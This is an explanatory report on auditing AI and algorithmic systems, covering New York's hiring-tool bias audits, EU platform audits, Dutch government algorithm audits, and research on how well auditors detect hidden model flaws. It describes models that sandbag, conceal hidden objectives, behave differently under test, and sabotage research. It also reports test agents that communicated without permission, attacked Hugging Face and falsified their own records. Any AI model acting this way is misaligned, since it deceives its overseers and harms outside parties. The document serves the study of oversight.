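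Many employers without audits may not be breaking the law, because it requires an audit only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two retailers use the same software. One gives the software's score a weight of 40%, an interview 30% and a work test 30%, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, so it doesn't. Outsiders can't see these weights, and each retailer decides for itself whether the law applies.

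The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. Some are innocent, such as not using a covered tool, or sending the notice by email instead of posting it. Others would be violations, such as not knowing about the law, or getting an audit and hiding the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has broken the law, a problem the study calls "null compliance". The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

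The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Because the students searched only a few months after enforcement began, the finding is best read as a record of the law's early days.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a motive to withhold poor results, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have stopped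 using the tool.

A larger search by Gerchick and colleagues had similar results. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work, they had found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central collection, and employers often replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

They also found that missing data could change many of the results. For example, suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 51 of 150 women, a ratio of 0.85. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool selected five of them. If all 50 were women, the tool would have selected 56 of 200 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.70. The employer has to publish the number of people with unknown sex or race, but the auditor leaves them out of the ratio.

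### How well did the city enforce the law?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by phoning the city's 311 hotline. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. (Their consulting firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

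The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found at least 17 potential problems in the same material where the department had found one. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, but the gap suggests that the department's reviewers didn't look carefully or didn't know what to look for. DLA Piper reports that they hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit.

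Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had already told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. She also said that it had received few complaints. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, since most of the test calls were misrouted and a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved.

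According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. *Null Compliance* had criticized the law for giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely conducted them.

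The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More staff could fix the poor reviews, but Local Law 144 still wouldn't let them make an employer stop using a tool with a low ratio. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) doesn't change this, because it only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

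### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers far more than AI. An auditor checks whether a social network gives users a way to contact it, explains why it removes posts, and limits the risks its recommendation algorithm poses to society.

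The European Commission's rules for these audits require a platform to verify its auditor's skills and independence, and the report must give a clear opinion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. IEU Monitoring explains that the platform sends the report to the Commission and a national regulator, and must publish a response to the auditor's recommendations.

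Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did most of the early audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. Auditors grade a platform's compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments, or negative, and then usually give an overall opinion.

| | First round, published in 2024 | Second round, published in 2025 |
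|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Platforms with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Obligations graded positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations graded positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations graded negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors graded only 6% of obligations as negative, but 83% of platforms failed because one negative grade can be enough to make the whole opinion negative. If a platform had 50 obligations, each with an independent 6% chance of a negative grade, it would have only about a 5% chance of avoiding one. The overall opinion is therefore of little use for comparing platforms, because a platform that answers some complaints late can get the same opinion as one that ignores half its duties.

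The share of negative grades could have fallen from 11% to 6% without any platform improving. The three grades in each round add up to 100%, so they exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and the negative share can fall if auditors decline to judge the hardest obligations. The second round also included four platforms that had not published an audit before. KPMG is itself one of the auditors, so it has some interest in showing that the audits work.

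Published counts of failures differ. KPMG's 84% comes to 16 of the 19 platforms in the first round, whereas Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 with adverse or qualified opinions.

### When auditors decline to conclude

In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on roughly 17% to 20% of obligations for each of Facebook, Instagram and the clothing retailer Zalando, the highest shares in that round. Zalando's auditor said it lacked evidence. Facebook and Instagram had high shares mainly because the Commission was already investigating them. Their auditor gave no overall opinion on either.

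X, formerly Twitter, was also under investigation. Its auditor gave no obligation a grade worse than "positive with comments", but gave the company a negative opinion overall because of the number of investigations. Another company's auditor gave no verdict because that company was under investigation.

DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that in the first round X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, gave X negative opinions on duties that the Commission was still investigating, including the management of risks to society. This broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through their industry group. X then changed auditors, while the other platforms kept theirs. An auditor that wants to keep its client could easily conclude that X was punishing FTI for its criticism, though the change doesn't prove this.

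FTI's approach of giving an opinion on duties under investigation seems better than staying silent, provided that the report explains what evidence the auditor had. Those duties are usually the ones that matter most, so the public most needs an audit to cover them. The case for silence is still reasonable, because the Commission can demand documents that an auditor may never see, and a wrong opinion could confuse the investigation.

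### How differently auditors read the same duty

Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative grade in the first round, but had the highest share of negative grades in the second. Its compliance may have worsened, but part of the change could come from the grading. Its auditor graded whole articles of the Act, and KPMG applied each grade to every obligation in the article. If a platform failed one of six obligations in an article, this method would count six failures, while grading each obligation separately would count one.

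Auditors also differ in what they test. KPMG found that some relied on the platform's internal controls, some tested the results directly, and many did both, often without explaining which method they used for which duty. Zalando's auditor often found controls in place but never considered them sufficient by themselves.

The clearest findings concern specific duties. When a platform decides on a user's report of illegal content, it must promptly tell the user the decision and explain how to challenge it. In the second round of audits, ten of the 23 audit reports contained a negative opinion on this duty, more than on any other. An auditor can check compliance by sampling, for example, 100 user reports and looking for a reply to each.

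The duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children's health, is much vaguer. KPMG found that auditors often graded compliance as "positive with comments", and attributes this partly to the duty's broad and subjective wording. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) is more critical. It says auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess these risks meaningfully, especially those from recommendation algorithms. It supports the decision in some reports to disclose the benchmarks that platforms had set for themselves, because readers can then see that one platform passed because it allowed itself, say, 14 days to answer a complaint while another allowed itself two.

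The second round of audits produced no negative opinions on recommendation algorithms. But KPMG says platforms still don't explain well enough how much weight their algorithms give to different factors. For example, a video platform might say that it considers what users watch and whom they follow, without saying which counts for more.

The audits' contribution to enforcement is unclear. By January 2026, according to KPMG, the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations. Three of the investigations had ended, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. KPMG attributes the investigations to platforms' answers to those requests, not to the audits.

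### Governments auditing their own algorithms

National audit offices check how governments spend money and run services. They are independent of the departments they examine, which can't choose a friendlier auditor.

The Netherlands Court of Audit has done some of the most useful work. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) found that the government algorithms it examined could be analysed and were not "black boxes". *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* describes, for other audit offices, the framework of questions and risks that the court wrote for auditing algorithms and tested on real cases.

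A year later the office applied its requirements to nine algorithms, including one that helped to process applications for rent allowance, which thousands of people claim. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks such as bias, data leaks, unauthorised access and poor control over how the algorithm performed. The minister responsible, the State Secretary for Digitisation, acted immediately and promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings.

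Nine algorithms are too few to estimate how many others would fail, but the result is easy to understand because the auditors applied the same basic requirements to all nine. Three algorithms met them, so a government can meet such requirements.

Other audit offices have published methods for auditing AI. In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued an accountability framework for AI. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions and procedures for auditors in each area. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain jointly wrote a guide to auditing machine learning. Neither document includes figures on how many systems pass.

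The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) later surveyed 70 public bodies about their use of AI, and they reported 433 systems. For more than half of these, the bodies said they hadn't weighed the benefits against the risks. Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, were in the government's public register of algorithms. The figures are self-reported, and the Court noted that the bodies have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

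More recent checks suggest the problems continue. *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (Dutch News, 2026) reports that in February 2026 inspectors from the Dutch justice ministry criticised the algorithms the probation service used to judge whether offenders might reoffend. In August the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's government manages its AI. The city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 and still relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used, according to *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, Route Fifty, 2026). The city replied that its latest yearly report had listed a record number of tools, which could mean agencies are reporting more honestly, using more AI, or both.

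### What the more useful audits had in common

The Dutch audit of nine algorithms produced clear results and a quick response. The auditors had fixed criteria and a legal right to see the evidence, and a minister had to answer to parliament. The other two schemes lack at least part of this.

| | Criteria | Access to evidence | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A formula without a pass mark | What the employer or vendor provides | The city can fine an employer for having no audit, but not for a low ratio |
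| EU, Digital Services Act | Legal duties, some of them vague | Platforms must give auditors the access they need | The platform must respond, and the Commission can investigate and fine it |
| Netherlands, 2022 | The audit office's basic requirements | A legal right to government records | Ministers answer to parliament, but the audit office can't fine anyone |

The comparison is not a fair test, because public bodies have fewer trade secrets than companies and can't threaten to switch auditors. Still, the pattern also holds within the European audits, where auditors gave their firmest verdicts on duties that were easy to check.

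Who decides which systems need an audit affects whether outsiders can spot a missing one. The Dutch office chose its nine algorithms, and the Commission designates the platforms that fall under the EU's rules. When the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their audits by December 2025, KPMG could name them because it was publicly known that they were supposed to have one. In New York, each employer decides whether the law covers it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether an audit is missing.

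## How much must an auditor see to reach a sound conclusion?

The Dutch auditors had a legal right to government records, but most people who check AI for private companies see much less. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models in December 2025 could only send a model questions and read its answers. Whether that is enough depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. It may be enough to show that a chatbot gives bad advice, but not that it never will or that its developer is careful.

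### What each kind of access can reveal

Suppose a company claims that its medical chatbot doesn't recommend dangerous doses of medicines.

| What the auditor can see | What this might reveal | What the auditor might still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the auditor's questions | A dangerous dose for a common drug | Dangerous answers to questions nobody thought to ask |
| The model's internals | Signs that the model treats tests differently from real questions | What the signs mean, since they are hard to interpret |
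| Training data | An outdated table of doses | Faults that don't come from any particular document |
| Company documents | An earlier test that the chatbot failed | Anything staff didn't write down |
| Staff | That engineers switched off a safety filter for a week | Anything staff don't know or won't admit |

Auditors call the first kind black-box access. An auditor can learn a lot this way, because a single dangerous answer is enough to disprove the company's claim. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators can't efficiently cover the vast number of possible inputs, so their results depend on how skilfully they question the model. It adds that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

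White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate calculations behind each answer). *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" access to mean access to code, documentation, data and the company's own test results.

Papers use "grey-box" access to mean different things. *Expanding External Access* uses it for a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, hidden instructions and records of the tools a system used, but not the model's internals. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw instead of relying on the label.

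Sometimes the auditor also needs a version of the system without its safeguards. The medical chatbot might give safe answers only because a separate filter blocks the dangerous ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test such versions to learn how severe the harm could be if the safeguards failed.

Even full access to the company wouldn't show an auditor everything. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. For example, nurses might use abbreviations that the chatbot misreads, and the company's engineers might never think to try them.

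Companies have good reasons to limit access, because wider access makes it easier for someone to steal the weights, and an auditor who works for several developers could leak one's secrets to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, or run tests in a secure computing environment that also stops the company from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, have tried such an environment, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. The law may not settle what an auditor can demand, and the dispute over the word "materials" in Illinois's law could be an example.

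### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit of a frontier developer. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What a reader may believe | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, the model's written reasoning, some documents and key staff | The auditor found no glaring problems in the system examined | Dangerous abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
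| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals, samples of training logs and data, safety records, staff in several departments | The company followed its procedures in the areas sampled, and the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full internals of every model, all training data, authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true, and the auditor would have caught most concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
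| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The auditor would quickly catch even a determined and well-funded cheat | Completely new ways of cheating |

At level 1, an auditor might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of queries that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This doesn't mean that the model can't help. Brundage and colleagues admit that such work wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

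Level 2 is a big improvement because the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's word. For example, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A reader who suspects a company of lying would need level 3 or 4, and neither was feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They guessed that level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

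They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

The levels are useful, but each combines access with time, and the two can vary separately. An auditor might see a model's full internals for only three days, or spend a year just sending it questions. A reader would need to know how much access and time the auditor had, as well as the level.

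### What a clean result shows

If the auditor asks the medical chatbot 3,000 dosage questions and gets no dangerous answers, the chatbot could still have a failure rate too low to show up in that many tests.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n clean results in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

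(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). So np ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If people ask the chatbot 10 million dosage questions, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 dangerous answers. The real number could be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000.

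A single dangerous answer in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1 in 630. To lower it to 1 in a million, the auditor would need 3 million clean tests. A bound of 1 in 1,000 may be good enough for ordinary mistakes, but it clearly isn't for a failure that could kill thousands of people. In that case, an auditor would need other evidence, such as proof that a separate safeguard works.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times, the chatbot might get all 30 versions of a question right or all 30 wrong. The auditor would then in effect have only 100 tests, and the bound would be 3%, or 300,000 dangerous answers in 10 million.

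The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose 2% of real questions are about small children, and the chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 10% of those. It would give 20,000 dangerous answers in 10 million, twice the supposed upper bound. An auditor who asked only about adults could run a million tests without seeing a dangerous answer.

A model that recognises tests is even harder to audit, because realistic questions may not reveal how it behaves in use. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites evidence that frontier models can behave differently when they are being evaluated. If the chatbot is careful only when it detects a test, an auditor can use 3,000 clean results to bound its failure rate in tests, but not with patients.

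### Can auditors find what a model hides?

Researchers have studied this with auditing games, in which one team gives a model a secret flaw and other teams try to find it. The organisers know the right answer, which is rarely true in a real audit.

In Anthropic's 2025 game, the flaw was a hidden objective. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores their answers and can have odd preferences. Anthropic trained a model to exploit these preferences, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without the data failed.

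This is good evidence that access matters, but four teams and one model are a very small sample. The training data may also have been unusually helpful. Anthropic had trained the model on documents that described the reward model's preferences in plain English, so a team that searched the data could read about them. A real model might pick up a bad objective that no document mentions.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the flawed model using one that anyone can download. They didn't repeat the contest between teams, so their work doesn't confirm that teams with more access do better. They found that simple black-box methods failed. One trick had made the original model reveal information about its objective in 11.4% of attempts, but it almost never worked on the new one. When they looked inside the model,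 they found a pattern of activity that appeared when it exploited the preferences. They don't know whether auditors would have understood what the pattern meant.

Taylor and colleagues got quite different results from a game that tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. One team trained five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests, and the other three were innocent but designed to look suspicious. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and could examine their internals, but classified only one correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. After another 80 hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

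Retraining was still the most useful technique. A single example of a correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But retraining sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the game with other organisations, notes that outside testers don't always have the access needed to retrain a model.

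Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding what it does. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic researcher working with an automated auditing tool read records of how five models behaved and correctly sorted the three saboteurs from the two innocent models within two hours. But the saboteurs hadn't learned to conceal their actions, and Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model that recognised the audit might have escaped detection.

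*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for deeper access. Each of its 56 models had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, which an AI agent tried to identify. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best black-box tool, which automatically tried many varied prompts. The tools that examined the models' internals did worse than that black-box tool. On the models that were best at hiding their behaviour, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent less successful. The scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

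The agent was a fairly small AI model, and a human expert might have made better use of the internals. Auditors should have deep access but shouldn't get credit for access alone. An auditor who reports examining a model's activations should also report whether the method has ever detected a known flaw in a model.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills communicated with one another without permission and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also falsified some of their own records. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to analyse the incident.

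Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report, published on 26 August, answers seven questions about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning, including one that OpenAI added about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It doesn't assess OpenAI against any criteria, so strictly speaking it is an investigation rather than an audit.

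OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, or the company's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but METR hadn't seen it beforehand and didn't check its claims, so METR's work isn't an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

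METR took no payment but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't public, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes this. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR's private report included more than 100.

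The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, which record what an agent did and its written reasoning, and soon had about 285. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board where they communicated. They learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of the transcripts, so a report published after the first visit would have missed this.

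METR checked how complete its final set of agents was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had sent them. It found a clear or likely sender for all but one, and concludes that the agents in its set sent "well over 95%" of the messages. That is slightly too confident on the sample alone, since one miss in 100 is consistent with up to about 4.7% of messages coming from agents outside the set. But sampling is a much better check than accepting the company's word that the records were complete.

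The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which the company had shut down. Even so, they saw far more than the typical outside investigator described in *AI Forensics*, who can observe only a system's inputs and outputs unless its owner cooperates.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (pieces of words) long, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* points out this overlap and the free credits.

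METR acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes, once missing a large amount of data, and often accepted an attacking agent's account of its own behaviour. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but weren't confident they would have noticed any. They defend using the model by saying that three people couldn't have read so much in six days without AI. This is true, but it is also a reason to assign more people and allow more time. If OpenAI had allowed it, they could have given a sample of transcripts to another company's model and compared the results.

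Some critics argued online that the chosen period began too late, because agents were already communicating without permission on 26 June. They thought the investigators should have asked for earlier records and withdrawn if OpenAI refused. The reply was that the causes of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope. METR received one transcript from 26 June, but relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing between then and 6 July. Withdrawing would have been a strong protest, but it would have left the public with only the accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

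A more serious concern is that METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill. It had no right to return after the first visit, and it got the fuller records because OpenAI invited it back. METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have had less reason to worry.

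## Which parts of an audit need a human?

METR's investigators had an OpenAI model do most of their reading because three people couldn't have read it all in six days. Other auditors have the same problem, and AI tools can now do some audit work at least as well as people. A person still has to decide what the audit should cover, talk to staff and take responsibility for the conclusion. A person also has to check the tools' work, because the tools miss a lot.

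| Task | What AI tools can do | What a person should still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records | Read everything and flag suspicious passages | Read the worst cases and a random sample of the rest |
| Generating test cases | Write and run thousands of tests | Choose the dangers to test for, and check that the tests resemble real use |
| Scoring outputs | Score every answer against a written rule | Score a sample by hand to measure the tool's errors |
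| Interviewing staff | Suggest questions | Ask them |
| Choosing scope and criteria | Suggest risks and find the relevant rules | Make the choice and defend it |
| Judging whether a deviation is material | Give a second opinion | Decide |
| Signing | Nothing that would count | Sign |

### Reading the records

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) is the best direct comparison of human and AI auditors. One researcher carried out 10 research projects honestly, then produced 12 versions with planted flaws that led to wrong conclusions. Twenty-five people did 104 audits of these projects, with 90 minutes per audit. They could use AI assistants and run experiments, but the AI auditors couldn't run experiments.

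The human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of each kind, the sabotaged project had the higher suspicion score 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 73%. The human auditors fully identified 17% of the planted flaws they encountered, and Fable 5.1 identified 32%. With so few projects, these differences could be due to chance.

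False alarms were common too. People thought sabotage more likely than not in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged projects, but also in 17 of 49 audits of projects that weren't sabotaged. Suppose a company has 10,000 projects and 100 of them are sabotaged. At those rates, auditors would correctly flag about 55 projects and wrongly flag more than 3,400.

People and models found partly different flaws, which is a good reason to use both. Even together, they never fully identified 13 of the 33 flaws.

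A test by Treutlein and colleagues shows how an automated tool and a human auditor can complement each other. The tool produced about 2,100 conversations, but its overall report flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the tool summarised and averaged them. The human auditor caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The auditor had only two hours, and reading all 2,100 conversations at ten minutes each would have taken 350 hours.

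### Writing the tests

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates the testing of AI models. A person describes in ordinary language what to investigate, such as whether a model flatters its users. One AI model then invents situations and talks to the model under test. A second AI model scores the conversations and passes the worst ones to a person.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* measured three such tools on models with planted faults. One tool wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs the tests separated models with the behaviour from those without it. Another found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review many conversations to confirm them. The third played the hidden-objective game that three of four human teams had won. It succeeded 13% of the time alone and 42% when many copies pooled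 their findings. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the tool, so these results may overstate its ability.

AI-written tests often look artificial, which matters if a model behaves better when it notices a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a model pairs of conversations, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it which was real. The model chose the audit only 4.6% of the time, when 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Giving the auditing tool real instructions and code from deployed products raised this to 32.8%, but did not significantly change how often the tested models cheated.

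A model's answers may also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce found models tended to answer more cautiously when the questioner appeared to be an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average.

### Scoring the answers

Automated graders can be too lenient or too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models and human clinicians graded the same 50 medical answers. Each model passed 10 to 16 answers that the stricter clinician failed, and failed one to four that the same clinician passed. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader of legal answers was too strict. It rejected 15% of the answers that people thought correct and accepted only 3% of those they thought wrong.

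Published error rates need careful reading. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts checked 270 grades from a safety grader. The grader missed 26 harmful answers and wrongly flagged ten harmless ones. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but this divides the 26 misses by all 270 answers rather than by the harmful ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 answers were harmful, so the grader missed about 13% of them.

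An auditor also can't assume that a grader will do as well on a new task. *BenGER* (2026) found that graders of German legal reasoning agreed with people less on several measures when an AI had written the answer. Auditors of AI systems mostly have to score AI-written answers. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists other known weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers and sensitivity to the wording of instructions, and offers a tool for testing graders before use.

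### Scope, materiality and interviews

An automated tool can narrow an audit without anyone intending it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI agent summaries of conversations that Petri had produced from its standard instructions, which focus on dramatic situations such as sabotage. In runs where the agent read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test Petri's theories. It got better at finding some faults but missed others it would normally have found.

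Choosing criteria also involves decisions that data cannot settle. A model could calculate every version of the warehouse test in seconds, but someone still has to choose between the 80% rule and a significance test, and explain the choice to the retailer and the rejected applicants.

AI does fairly well at judging compliance from documents. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) contains 120 extracts from technical files for fictional systems, including hiring software. Three legal experts scored each extract from 1 to 5 for compliance with an article of the EU's AI Act. The best model was within one point of the experts' median score on all but seven extracts. But o3 mini gave a score above the median in 54% of cases and below it in only 2%. The experts also disagreed with each other, giving one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that agrees with the median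 is useful, but in such a case somebody still has to decide whether the company has a serious problem.

Models may be better than people at resisting pressure from a client. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) asked nine models to estimate items in a fictional manufacturer's accounts. The client's finance chief then told them, without evidence, that their estimate was too high. The models lowered it in only 2 of 371 trials. Human auditors in earlier experiments often partly gave in to clients, though the pressure in those experiments was not directly comparable.

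But when the audit firm's own partner in charge made the same unsupported complaint, Google's Gemma 4 31B lowered its estimate in all 38 trials and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48. The GPT-6 and Claude models rarely lowered theirs. An audit firm that wanted to please a client could therefore choose a model that responds this way and have the partner complain.

Interviews are the hardest of these tasks to automate. Marino and colleagues gave their models only documents, whereas human assessors may also use interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents are as useless as none. That is an exaggeration, but an engineer can tell auditors which documents matter. A chatbot could ask 200 recruiters the same questions, but an employee who fears for their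 job may not want to type an accusation into it.

### How the tools can mislead

An auditing model may have the same blind spots as the model it examines. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are highly accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. If a medical chatbot recommends an outdated dose and the model grading it also rates that dose as safe, the grader will pass the answer.

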